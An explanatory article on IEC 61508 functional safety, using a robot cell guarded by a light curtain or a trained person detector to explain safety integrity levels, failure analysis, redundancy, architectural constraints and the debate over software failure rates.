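# Why functional safety depends on predictable failure, and why learned behaviour is hard to assess

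## What functional safety is and what it asks of a system

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. It matters wherever a device has to act to keep people from harm, such as the interlock on a machine guard, the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant or a railway signal. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the field's general standard, IEC 61508, and its basic guide to the standard (IEC, 2004) uses an electric motor to show what counts as functional safety. A heat sensor in the windings that cuts the current before the motor overheats is an example of functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it does not have to respond to anything.

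Engineers built protective logic from electromechanical relays until the 1980s, according to Lundteigen's *Functional Safety* (2026). When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety work. Relay circuits were fairly easy to understand and check, but software was harder to verify, and a fault in it could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it. The industry responded with IEC 61508, first published in 1998. Similar doubts have returned with machine learning, where engineers fit a component's behaviour to data instead of writing it as rules, and it is not obvious that the standard covers such components.

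### A robot cell with two possible guards

A robot arm stacks boxes inside a fence. Workers bring in pallets through the fence's one opening, and if a person comes through it while the arm is moving, the arm must stop.

One way to achieve this is a light curtain, a row of infrared beams across the opening with a receiver opposite each emitter. When anything interrupts a beam, the curtain switches off its output, and heavy-duty relays cut the power to the arm. The other way is a camera above the cell and a person detector, a trained program that searches each image for people and triggers the same relays when it finds someone.

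The camera can cover the whole floor and let pallets pass without stopping the robot. A light curtain guards only a plane, and without extra logic it stops the robot for pallets as well as people. Once a worker has stepped right through, the beams are clear again and the curtain alone no longer protects anyone standing inside.

Most of the field's vocabulary can be applied to this cell. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), the volume of IEC 61508 that holds the definitions, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, which here is the moving arm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from unacceptable risk. The equipment under control is the machinery that brings the hazard, in this case the robot arm and its gripper. The controller that runs the stacking program is classed separately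 as the equipment's control system. A safety function is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to one specific hazardous event. In the cell, the function is to stop the arm when a person enters, before the person can reach it, and the safe state is an arm at rest with its drives unpowered.

That safe state is convenient because a robot can nearly always stop. The IEC notes that some equipment is safe only while something keeps controlling it. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot be made safe by switching it off.

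In *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, Ladkin (2008) criticises the definition of risk by applying it literally to his bicycle. He is certain to scratch himself on it sooner or later, so the probability of harm is 1. He must then combine that probability with a severity, but neither the severity of a scratch nor that of a fatal collision gives a sensible answer. The practical solution is to treat each hazardous event separately and ask, as Lundteigen does after Kaplan and Garrick, what could go wrong, how often it happens and what the consequences are.

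Ladkin's other complaint, which can't be fixed in the same way, is that the IEC defines tolerable risk by "the current values of society". When he wrote, more than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads, but Germans kept driving, so the roads were safe by this definition. Every numerical target in functional safety starts from a judgement about how much risk people will tolerate, however exact the arithmetic that follows.

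The remaining terms describe how a guard goes wrong. If a transistor in one of the curtain's receivers sticks in the "on" position, that defect is a fault. When a worker's arm blocks the beam months later, the curtain's logic still registers the beam as clear, and this wrong internal state is an error. The robot keeps moving, which is a failure, the loss of the required function. exida's *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance* (2010) counts a failure as dangerous when the function does not respond to a demand, and as safe when the function goes to its safe state without a demand. A dirty lens that stops the robot every ten minutes is therefore a safe failure, which is expensive but does not injure anybody.

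### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

The specification of a safety function must state what the function does and how reliably it must do it. The IEC guide gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts for cleaning. The hazard analysis determines what the function must do, which is to apply the brake before the cover rises more than 5 mm and stop the blade within one second. The risk assessment determines how reliable the function must be, based on how bad the injury could be (a bruise or a lost hand) and how often somebody lifts the cover (many times a day or less than once a month). For this machine, the guide arrives at "SIL2" (safety integrity level 2).

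A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades of how dependable a safety function must be, with SIL 4 the highest. In the robot cell, if a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the arm takes half a second to stop, the light curtain must stand at least 0.8 metres outside the arm's reach. The risk assessment would then set the SIL that this safety function must meet.

Each grade has numerical target ranges for dangerous failures, and the measure used depends on how often the function has to act. If the function is needed less than once a year, engineers use the average probability that it fails dangerously when needed. If it is needed once a year or more, or runs continuously, they use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

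| SIL | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction (low demand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |

The risk-reduction column is the reciprocal of the per-demand column. With the function in place, the hazardous event occurs at a rate equal to the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. In an example from IEC (2022), one person would die about every 10 years without a safety function. A function that cuts this risk by a factor of 80 lengthens the interval to about 800 years. It may therefore fail on no more than one demand in 80, a probability of 0.0125, which falls in the SIL 1 band.

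Workers enter a robot cell many times a day, so the hourly column applies there. In an invented example, the plant will tolerate one serious injury in 1,000 years of running the cell, and half of all dangerous failures of the guard would injure someone before anybody noticed the failure. The guard may then fail dangerously once in 500 years, or about 4.4 million hours, which is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and so SIL 2. For a single safety-related system, IEC 61508 allows no target below 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is one dangerous failure in roughly 114,000 years, or below 10⁻⁵ per demand. IEC says these limits reflect what relatively complex systems can achieve at present. According to Lundteigen, some industries rule out SIL 4, the highest level, as unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

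The standard does not set the SIL for any particular function or require a specific method for determining it. Besides a numerical target, a SIL sets how rigorous the design, testing and documentation must be, because a calculated failure rate leaves out some kinds of failure, especially design mistakes.

Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, warns that engineers tend to study how a safety function fails and forget to ask how much risk it removes when it works perfectly. This warning applies directly to the camera. According to Fowler, harm can occur because a guard did not operate, or because it operated but was ineffective in the circumstances. A guard can also create a risk by acting at the wrong time or in the wrong way. A target such as 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour has to cover all of these cases. The light curtain can work as designed and still give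 no protection to a worker already inside the fence, and a reliability calculation for its transistors would never reveal that problem.

IEC 61508 is the general standard, and individual industries have their own. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, European railway signalling engineers follow EN 50129, and aircraft software developers follow DO-178C.

### What a trained network is

The person detector is a neural network, a long calculation that starts from the brightness values of an image's pixels. The first layer multiplies these values by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero. It passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. A detector can have millions of weights. They start out random, so the output is meaningless until the network is trained. In supervised learning, people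 collect a large set of inputs and label each with the right answer, here a box around every person in the picture. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) illustrates this approach with images labelled "pedestrian". A training program runs an image through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats this many times. Engineers then freeze the weights and install the network.

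Given a new image, the network returns a list of boxes, each with a score between 0 and 1. The engineers choose a threshold, say 0.5, and the robot stops when any box scores higher. Lowering the threshold makes the robot stop more often for things like a coat on a hook, while raising it makes the detector miss more people. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that boxes with a score of 0.9 contain a person nine times in ten, even though the score looks like a probability. The network also contains no written description of a person that an engineer could read and correct.

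The words fault, error and failure are harder to apply to a learned detector. A broken camera cable is clearly a fault. But suppose that the camera, the computer and the program are all working correctly, and the detector gives a score of 0.2 to a worker crouching in grey overalls on a grey floor. The robot keeps moving, which is certainly a failure, but it is hard to say where the fault is. One could blame the training images, the threshold, or some combination of the weights, though none of these is a defect in the plain sense that a stuck transistor is.

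### Predictable under failure

The IEC guide calls a system "low complexity" if the failure modes of every component are well defined and engineers can completely determine how the system behaves when a fault is present. Its example is a limit switch wired to cut the power to a motor when a moving part presses it. Analog Devices' *Unpacking IEC 61508*, a chip maker's blog on the standard, compares this class with a stricter category, "type A", which also requires dependable data on how often the parts fail. Together these conditions give a usable meaning to "predictable under failure": engineers know the ways the system can fail, the effects of each failure, and a bound on how often failures occur.

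In the limit-switch circuit, a contact can weld shut, so that the motor keeps running when it should stop, or fail to close, so that the motor does not start. Records from large numbers of similar contacts give an upper limit on how often each failure happens. Engineers can also start from existing lists of failures. For machinery, the draft of ISO 13849-2 (ISO, 2026) contains fault lists for mechanical, pneumatic, hydraulic and electrical parts.

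None of the three can replace the others. A designer who knows the failure modes and their effects can make the harmless failures the most likely ones, but needs a frequency to determine whether the result reaches SIL 2. A frequency alone only summarises how often things went wrong under past conditions. Without knowing the failure modes, nobody can tell whether a new floor colour or shift pattern will introduce another.

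Most modern safety equipment already cannot be analysed as completely as the limit switch. The IEC concedes that programmable systems are usually so complex that nobody can in practice determine every failure mode or test all possible behaviour. A light curtain normally contains microprocessors, so it is one of these complex systems, but its job is still very small. Its required behaviour fits into one sentence (a blocked beam switches the output off), a technician can check every beam with a test rod, and an analyst can examine how the failure of each part would affect that behaviour.

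No sentence of that kind describes what the person detector has to do in terms of pixels. Its camera and processor have failure modes like any other electronics, and the methods for those still apply. The open question is whether anyone can still list the ways in which the trained network between them fails, say what each failure does to the robot, or bound how often each occurs.

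## How hardware is made to fail in known ways

The arm in the robot cell stops when its relays cut the power. Inside a relay, current through a coil holds a metal contact closed against a spring. When the current stops, the spring pulls the contact open and the arm loses power. The light curtain supplies the coil current only while it detects that every beam is clear, so a blocked beam stops the arm. A cut cable, a burnt-out coil or a dead power supply also stops the arm, because each interrupts the same current.

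Engineers call this fail-safe design. If the relay were wired so that the curtain had to send a current to stop the arm, the circuit would work just as well on the day of installation. But if a forklift later cut the cable, the opening would be unguarded, and nobody would know until a worker walked in and the arm kept moving.

If a surge welds the contact shut, the spring is too weak to open it and the arm keeps its power. Fail-safe design makes most failures harmless, but engineers still have to find and count the rest. In the introduction to part 2 of IEC 61508, the IEC says the standard does not rely on the idea of "fail safe", because the idea suits fairly simple equipment with well-defined failure modes and the standard covers much more. A microprocessor has no equivalent of the spring, so it can fail with its output on or off.

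### Sorting the failures

To find and count the remainder, engineers carry out a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis, which in practice is a long table. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* lists columns that include the component, its function, a way it can fail, the causes and effects of that failure, how often it happens, and whether an automatic test would detect it. An analyst goes through the circuit diagram part by part and fills in a row for every failure mode.

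If a receiver transistor sticks "on", the failure is dangerous because the arm keeps moving when someone blocks the beam. If it sticks "off", the arm stops, so the failure is safe.

The analyst then asks whether the curtain can detect the dangerous fault itself. It can, for example, switch an emitter off for a moment and check that the matching receiver goes dark. If the receiver still registers light, the curtain switches off its own output and the arm stops. The analyst records a fault caught this way as a dangerous detected failure. If no automatic test can find the fault, the analyst records it as a dangerous undetected failure. It then goes unnoticed until a technician does a periodic manual check, known as a proof test, or until someone walks through the curtain and the arm fails to stop.

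Rausand would class the emitter check as a reference diagnostic, which compares a circuit with a value known in advance. A comparison diagnostic runs two units side by side and checks for differences in their data.

The failure rates come from industry databases or from a plant's own records, which the IEC prefers where they exist. Engineers usually quote the rates in failures per billion hours. Where a source gives only one rate for a whole component, the analyst has to divide it among the failure modes. For an integrated circuit, whose transistors nobody can analyse one at a time, analysts often assume that half the failures are safe and half dangerous. Analog Devices reports that some experts now disapprove of this assumption.

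The following invented example describes a light curtain with a single set of electronics and 1,000 failures per billion hours in total.

| Part and failure mode | Effect on the arm | Safe | Dangerous detected | Dangerous undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emitter goes dark | Stops | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Receiver stuck "off" | Stops | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Receiver stuck "on" | Keeps moving | 0 | 140 | 10 |
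| Processor fault | Stops in half of cases | 150 | 135 | 15 |
| Output switch stuck open | Stops | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Output switch stuck closed | Keeps moving | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| **Total** | | **600** | **350** | **50** |

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. Here it is 350 out of 400, or 87.5%. The safe failure fraction is the share of all failures that are either safe or detected, here 950 out of 1,000, or 95%. If the curtain always stops the arm in time when it detects a fault, the dangerous failure rate is the remaining 50 per billion hours, or 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is in the SIL 3 band. This is less than a quarter of the 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour that the plant would tolerate for the whole guard, which leaves room for relay failures.

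A rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in about 2,300 years, describes a large population of curtains, since no single curtain lasts that long. If 10,000 run for a year, about four will develop a dangerous fault that no automatic test finds. The rate holds only during the components' useful life, which the IEC says is often 8 to 12 years. After that, failures become more frequent, and the IEC calls the results of most such calculations "meaningless".

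The same analysis applies to the camera's hardware. The image sensor can go black, or the camera can freeze and keep sending the same picture, which is dangerous because a person who then walks onto the empty floor won't appear in it. Numbering the images in sequence would reveal the freeze. A bit can also flip in the computer's memory and change a weight in a neural network. But the table has no row for the worker in grey overalls who gets a score of 0.2, because no component has failed.

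### How quickly a test must find a fault

The calculation treated 350 of the 400 dangerous failures as harmless. This is valid only if the curtain detects the fault and stops the arm before anyone is hurt. For a safety function that acts often and has no backup, the IEC requires that the interval between automatic tests, plus the time needed to reach the safe state, be shorter than the process safety time. This is the time between a failure in the equipment and the hazardous event it would cause if the safety function didn't act. A warning lamp alone isn't enough, because the system has to bring the equipment to a safe state when it detects a fault.

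In the robot cell, the nearest equivalent is the time a worker takes to walk from the opening to the arm. If the curtain stands at the minimum distance of 0.8 metres, the walk takes half a second. The arm also takes half a second to stop, so no time is left to find a fault. Moving the curtain out to 1.2 metres would take up more floor space but give the self-test a quarter of a second.

Another way to earn credit for diagnostics is to test at least 100 times as often as the safety function has to act. If workers enter every 30 minutes on average, the curtain must test itself at least every 18 seconds. A new fault then goes unnoticed for 9 seconds on average, and the chance that somebody enters in those 9 seconds is about 0.5%.

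exida's *Properly Assessing Diagnostic Credit in Safety Instrumented Functions Operating in High Demand* argues that this threshold is excessive, because diagnostics get full credit above it and none below it. By the same rough arithmetic, a curtain that tests itself only ten times as often as people enter would still find about 95% of faults before the next person came in. Under the rule, however, all 400 dangerous failures would count. The rate would rise to 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the curtain would miss the plant's target.

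### Two channels and what they share

Some faults are hard to detect quickly enough, so engineers install a second device that can do the same job. In the robot cell, they can put two relays in series, so that if one relay's contact welds shut, the other can still cut the power and stop the arm.

Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults a system can have and still perform its function. A single relay has a fault tolerance of 0, and two in series have a fault tolerance of 1. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the general rule that a group of n channels that needs k of them to work tolerates n − k failures. Three sensors of which any two can trigger a stop therefore tolerate one fault. They cost more than a pair, but one faulty sensor can't stop the plant on its own.

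Diagnostics do not add to fault tolerance, however good they are. If one fault directly causes others, the IEC counts them all as a single fault. Designers may leave out a fault that is extremely unlikely, such as a solid mechanical linkage breaking, but they have to justify this in writing.

Calculations make redundancy look extremely effective. Suppose two of the invented curtains guard the opening, either can stop the arm, and a technician tests both thoroughly once a year. Each has about a 4.4 in 10,000 chance of developing an undetected dangerous fault during the year. If the two fail independently, the chance of both failing in the same year is about 1.9 in 10 million, or about once in 5 million years.

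In practice the two curtains do not fail independently. One power surge can damage the output switches of both. The automation company ABB's glossary, *Functional Safety Jargon Buster* (2018), gives the example of three flow sensors failing together in an overheated area. These are common-cause failures, and engineers allow for them with a factor called beta, the fraction of a device's failures that would also disable the other devices. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* gives 10% as a typical value.

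With a beta of 10%, both curtains fail together about once in 23,000 years. The second curtain makes the guard about 10 times better, rather than the 2,300 times better that full independence would give. The 61508 Association, an industry group that promotes the standard, gives formulas with the same structure for redundant channels in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024). One term contains the square of the failure rate, which is very small, and the others contain beta multiplied by the failure rate. Lundteigen and Rausand (2006) also note in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements* that common-cause failures often dominate in redundant systems.

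The result depends mainly on beta, and engineers disagree about its value. The blog post *IEC 61511 is Wrong About Systematic Failures* cites a report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, that recommends 11 to 20% for many common safety devices. The post gives the range in IEC 61508-6 as 1 to 10%. The two curtains would fail together about once in 11,000 years if beta were 20%, and less than once in 200,000 years if it were 1%.

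Designers can lower beta by separating the channels. Lundteigen reproduces a checklist for safety audits, and one item on it is whether the channels of a voting group are on independent circuit cards. Separate cards would not help if two trained person detectors both missed the same worker.

### Type A, type B and the architecture table

The invented curtain qualifies for SIL 3 by calculation alone. IEC 61508 adds a second test because engineers do not fully trust calculated failure rates. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) warns that the reliability of similar components can vary by up to a factor of 3 either side of the norm, depending on the stresses they face where they are installed. Tripling the curtain's 50 undetected failures per billion hours gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is only SIL 2. Lundteigen and Rausand add that analysts can overlook failure modes and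 that the calculation usually leaves out software. Lundteigen's lecture notes describe the additional rules as a limit on how far to trust the calculation.

These rules, called architectural constraints, cap the SIL that a designer may claim, whatever the calculated failure rate. The cap depends on the fault tolerance, the safe failure fraction and how well engineers understand the element. An element is a part of the system with its own job, typically a sensor, a controller or a final device such as a relay. Under IEC 61508-2, an element is type A if it meets the three conditions for predictable failure: its failure modes are well defined, engineers can completely determine how it behaves when a fault is present, and dependable data support the rates claimed for its dangerous failures, both detected and undetected.

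Every other element is type B, so one poorly understood component is enough to put the whole element in that category. Lundteigen gives the rule of thumb that switches, valves and electromechanical devices without programmed logic are type A, while controllers and smart sensors are usually type B. The relays in the cell would therefore be type A, and the curtain would be type B because it contains microprocessors. The camera's computer would also be type B, even without the network that runs on it.

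The table shows the highest SIL a designer may claim.

| Safe failure fraction | Type A, tolerates 0 faults | Type A, 1 fault | Type A, 2 faults | Type B, tolerates 0 faults | Type B, 1 fault | Type B, 2 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
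| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

The invented curtain has a safe failure fraction of 95% and no redundancy. With these figures, a designer may claim SIL 3 for a type A element but only SIL 2 for a type B element. The failure rates are identical in both cases. The limit is lower for type B because engineers do not fully know how such an element fails, in this case how the curtain's microprocessors behave when something in them breaks.

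The designer can recover the level by adding a second channel or by raising the safe failure fraction to 99%. With the same parts, reaching 99% means cutting the undetected dangerous failures from 50 to 10, which requires a diagnostic coverage of 97.5%. A type B element without redundancy may not be used for any SIL if its safe failure fraction is below 60%, no matter how rarely it fails.

For elements in series, the lowest level applies to the whole chain, so a SIL 3 relay behind a SIL 2 curtain gives a SIL 2 function. Parallel channels can reach a higher level than any of their members. Lundteigen gives an example in which four devices, none of which would exceed SIL 2 alone, reach SIL 4 when arranged as three parallel channels. The calculated failure rate, including common-cause failures, must still meet the SIL 4 target, which is much harder.

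The robot cell needs SIL 2, so by this table the single curtain would be acceptable. But real light curtains must meet a stricter rule. According to Analog Devices' *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF* (SFF is the safe failure fraction), the standard series for such devices, IEC 61496, allows no dangerous failure modes. For a single channel, this means 100% diagnostic coverage.

### How to inflate a safe failure fraction

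The safe failure fraction is the most disputed part of these rules, because a designer can raise it without making anyone safer. Lundteigen and Rausand pointed out in 2006 that the standard at the time counted every failure that was not dangerous as safe. A manufacturer could therefore raise the fraction by adding features unrelated to the safety function, since their failures would count as safe.

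Suppose the maker of the invented curtain adds a decorative display with 4,000 failures per billion hours, none of which affects the beams. The safe failure fraction becomes 4,950 out of 5,000, or 99%. The type B curtain moves from SIL 2 to SIL 3, although it still has 50 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 made this harder. According to Analog Devices, a failure now counts as safe only if it puts the system into a safe state or makes a safe state more likely. Failures with no direct effect on the safety function are no longer counted, so the display would not help. But if a part stops the arm whenever it fails, its failures would still count as safe. At 4,000 failures per billion hours, such a part would cause one needless stop in about 29 years, so hardly any customer would notice.

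An improvement to the design can also make the fraction worse. *Safe vs Dangerous* describes a chip that fails dangerously if its ground pin loses contact. The designer adds a second ground pin, so that both have to lose contact before the chip fails dangerously. But losing either pin brings the chip closer to a dangerous failure, and the 2010 definition can be read as counting that loss as a dangerous failure too. A single open pin is also very hard to detect. Under that reading, the calculated rate of undetected dangerous failures from this cause doubles, although the chip is safer.

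In *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF*, Analog Devices compares two devices to question whether the safe failure fraction rewards the right thing. One has expensive, reliable parts, no diagnostics and 50 dangerous failures per billion hours. The other has cheap parts and 5,000 dangerous failures per billion hours, but its diagnostics detect 99% of them. Both therefore have 50 undetected dangerous failures per billion hours, yet only the cheap device passes the safe failure fraction test for SIL 3. A LinkedIn poll on which device was preferable split evenly across 58 votes, but seven of the ten voters from the IEC working group responsible for the standard chose the reliable device.

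Some people who preferred the device with diagnostics seemed to assume that its tests would also catch failures caused by design mistakes, which the calculated rates leave out. This is probably the best argument for keeping the fraction, though it supports good diagnostics rather than counting safe failures. Despite its doubts, Analog Devices accepts that the fraction may be a good compromise, since simple rules can't cover every case.

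Lundteigen and Rausand proposed a replacement that divides only the dangerous detected failures by the total. The invented curtain would score 35%, and padding the design with the decorative display would lower this to 7%. The thresholds in the architecture table would need new values. Lundteigen and Rausand also left open whether the architectural constraints are needed at all, since it was not evident to them that the constraints capture complexity better than the existing calculations do.

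### Field data instead of the fraction

The table above belongs to Route 1H. The 2010 edition also offers Route 2H, which does not use the safe failure fraction or the distinction between type A and type B. According to Analog Devices, it grew out of a debate in the IEC committee around 2008. On Route 2H, the required fault tolerance depends only on the SIL and on how often the function acts. Lundteigen lists the minimum as 0 for SIL 1, 1 for SIL 3 and 2 for SIL 4. For SIL 2, it is 0 if the function acts less than once a year and 1 if it acts more often.

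In return, the manufacturer has to take the failure rates from operating records of similar devices in similar environments. It must also allow for uncertainty in those rates, for example by using a value high enough to give 90% confidence that the true rate is no higher. With fewer records, the manufacturer has to assume a higher failure rate.

There is no agreement on how much operating experience is enough. exida suggests 30 million operating hours across at least 10 different applications. Lundteigen calculates that 1,000 devices in use would take 3.4 years to reach this total, and the manufacturer would depend on its customers to report every failure properly.

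For the robot cell, this route is stricter than the table. Because workers enter many times a day, it would require a second channel for SIL 2, while Route 1H accepts a single curtain. Analog Devices objects that the redundancy requirements are unwieldy for robot safety systems, where space, weight and cost matter, and that the route is no use for a new electronic module, which has no operating records yet.

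Lundteigen warns that a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate earlier field data. If engineers retrained the camera's person detector every six months, a fleet of 1,000 cameras would collect only about 4.4 million hours on each version.

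## Deterministic causes and probabilities: why software gets no failure rate

The light curtain's figure of 1,000 failures per billion hours covers its emitters, receivers, processor and output switch, but not the program that the processor runs. A program does not wear out, so if a programmer made a mistake, every curtain of that model has contained the mistake since it left the factory.

IEC 61508 sorts all failures of a safety-related system into two kinds. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation of the hardware. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar will eliminate it. According to the notes to these definitions, reproduced in Ladkin (2018), *Systematic and random error in systems*,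 repairing a device without modifying it usually leaves the cause of a systematic failure in place, and an engineer can trigger the failure by simulating its cause. The causes listed in the notes include human error in the safety specification and errors in design, manufacture, installation and operation.

Ladkin points out that "random" here means "that your kit breaks", not what it means in statistics. Every other failure is systematic, however irregularly it happens. By that rule, even the camera's failure to detect the worker in grey overalls would be systematic, because nothing in the camera has degraded.

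### One bug, two descriptions

Suppose the curtain has a restart button outside the fence, which workers press to start the arm again after a stop. The program checks the beams and the button 100 times a second, but the programmer mistakenly wrote it to handle only one change per check. If someone presses the button in the same hundredth of a second as a beam becomes blocked, the program handles the button press and discards the change in the beam, so the arm keeps moving while a person walks in.

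This failure fits the definition. It happens every time that combination of inputs occurs, so a technician with a signal generator can reproduce it at will. Replacing the curtain with a new one of the same model doesn't fix it, because the new one runs the same program.

To the plant manager, however, the failures look random. Workers still enter twice an hour, and someone presses the button about once an hour at unrelated times. The chance that a press falls in the same hundredth of a second as a given entry is about 1 in 360,000, so the curtain fails about once in 180,000 hours, or roughly 20 years. That is 24 times as often as the plant would tolerate. A plant with 1,000 identical cells would have about one failure a week, at irregular times and in no particular cell. An analyst with only the dates could not tell these failures from those of a transistor.

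*Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) gives a mathematical argument that fixed faults in a program usually produce failures at exponentially distributed intervals if inputs arrive at random and failures are rare and independent of each other. Engineers use the same distribution for electronic parts that fail at a constant rate.

According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026), an assessor is uncertain both about which inputs trigger a failure and about which inputs the system will meet. Studying the program can remove the first uncertainty but not the second. Someone who fully understood the restart bug still couldn't predict when it would next let a worker through.

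Random hardware failures also look less random on closer inspection. Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* notes that analysing a failed chip may show that a wider metal track would have prevented the failure, which makes it sound like a design mistake. It also describes a camera that measures distance with a random error of 10 mm (one standard deviation). The designer must allow for five standard deviations, and can calculate how often an error will exceed even that. A sensor with an error of 5 mm would have removed the problem, so a design choice caused it. Analog Devices wonders whether random failures are simply those that can only be removed by an unwelcome design change, such as moving to a more expensive manufacturing process.

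So a failure can be deterministic, because its cause always produces it, and also random, because little is known about when that cause will occur.

### The case against software failure rates

People have argued about this since they first tried to measure software reliability. An engineer interviewed for *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) recalls contractors who said their software did not fail.

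Daniels and Tudor (2022) give a modern version of the sceptical case in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. They argue that software does not suffer from corrosion, fatigue or fungus, and that any number given for its reliability should be either 1 or 0. They mainly object to treating runs of a program as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with a fixed probability of success, like tosses of one coin. They imagine a program that adds 1 to a counter on each run. It works 65,535 times in a row, then fails on the next run because the counter wraps round to zero. Another program cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs without failure for 35,040 hours, until the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day.

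Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that neither example meets the conditions for a Bernoulli process. The trials have to be independent, so each must start from the same state, which programmers normally ensure by clearing the memory first. The program with the counter breaks this condition because it carries state over from every earlier run. In the other example, the date is an input, and no statistical method gives any confidence about an untried input.

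In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) call the failure to sample the dates a textbook mistake and no reason to give up statistics. They cite the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, which was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. Statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the system met this limit. The coin-toss model is plausible for such a system because a year may pass between demands, so one outcome should hardly affect the next.

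The critics have the stronger argument. Daniels and Tudor are right that a single run with known inputs either works or doesn't, but the plant manager needs to know how the software will handle future inputs, and nobody knows what those will be. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Daniels and Tudor allow that a fixed probability may be reasonable for a simple interlock that stores nothing between runs, and Ladkin agrees that engineers can't just look up the required number of hours in IEC 61508 and apply it to their program.

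But the probability also depends on how the program is used. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the relative frequencies of different inputs in use the operational profile, and notes that the same software can show very different reliability under different patterns of use. At a plant where nobody touches the restart button while the arm is running, the bug never causes a failure. If another plant runs the same program but mounts the button beside the opening, and workers press it within the same second as they break the beam, the curtain fails on about one entry in 100, or once every two days.

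### Graded techniques in place of a rate

The curtain's program therefore has a failure rate at each plant, but its maker has no good way to find it. Unlike a relay contact, a program usually has no records of similar items to estimate from. Its faults are unknown, and when somebody finds one, the maker corrects it and then has a different program. Testing before a system enters service can establish only fairly modest levels of reliability. The IEC's notes say that rates of systematic failure "cannot be accurately statistically quantified", because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. Similarly, in aviation, DO-178C sets several levels of rigour for software, and engineers may not treat a level as a failure rate.

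The integrity level began as a way around this problem. According to *SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, introduced it in guidelines for programmable systems because such systems were likely to contain design faults, which people thought could not be treated probabilistically. Each level originally stood for a suitable set of development methods, and IEC 61508 later added numerical failure targets.

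The standard now uses a separate grade for confidence in the design, called systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. *What do we know about software reliability?*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, describes it as a non-numerical quality. An element needs at least SC 3 to be part of a SIL 3 function, and developers can generally claim a higher grade if they used more of the listed techniques. The robot cell needs SIL 2, so its curtain would need a calculated failure rate in the right range and at least SC 2.

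Tables in part 3 of the standard mark techniques as "recommended" or "highly recommended" at each SIL. The techniques include programming rules, module testing, automatic code analysis and formal proof. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, explains that developers may substitute other techniques that meet the spirit of the standard. Assessors must also be more independent at higher levels, from at least a separate person at SIL 1 to a separate organisation at SIL 4.

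Annex C of part 3 adds three levels of rigour, R1 to R3. R1 has few or no objective criteria for when a technique has succeeded. A tester might walk through the curtain a hundred times while a colleague occasionally presses the restart button, and would almost certainly miss the bug. R2 requires objective criteria, such as a measure of how much the tests covered. If the measure counted pairs of inputs, it would show that no test had combined a button press and a blocked beam in the same check. R3 requires systematic reasoning that the property holds, such as a formal proof that a blocked beam always switches the output off. An attempt at this proof would fail and expose the bug. The annex suggests at least R1 for SIL 1 and SIL 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest available rigour for SIL 4, so the minimum for the robot cell would be R1 testing, which misses the bug.

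The techniques are meant to give the software 16 properties, which Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* lists:

- completeness
- correctness
- freedom from faults
- freedom from ambiguity
- simplicity and understandability
- freedom from interference
- the ability to be verified and validated
- predictability
- fault tolerance
- freedom from common-cause faults
- repeatability
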